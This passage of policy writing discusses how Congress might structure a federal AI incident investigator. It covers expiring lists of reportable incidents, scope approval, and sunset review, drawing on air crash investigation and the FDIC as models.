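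The definitions are the part of the law most likely to go out of date. Federal investigation of air crashes has lasted since 1926, despite enormous changes in aircraft, because the job of finding out why a plane crashed has stayed the same. Congress could make that job permanent for AI and let the list of reportable incidents expire every two or three years, with the old list in force until a new one replaced it. Some of the bills already allow for some updating. Moran's would let the Commerce Department set the reporting thresholds, and Warner's would require its board to reassess its tests and advice periodically. Someone other than the investigator should approve each new list, because an agency that sets its own scope is tempted to widen it, and the Office of Technology Assessment made enemies by expanding.

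A temporary design is better suited to a board that writes tests and technical advice than to one that investigates, because tests quickly go out of date and another agency can take them over. If Congress can agree only on a temporary investigator, it could still use the FDIC's arrangement, in which a review takes place on a set date and the board continues unless Congress votes to close or change it. The drawback is that a mediocre board would also continue unless its critics could find the votes.
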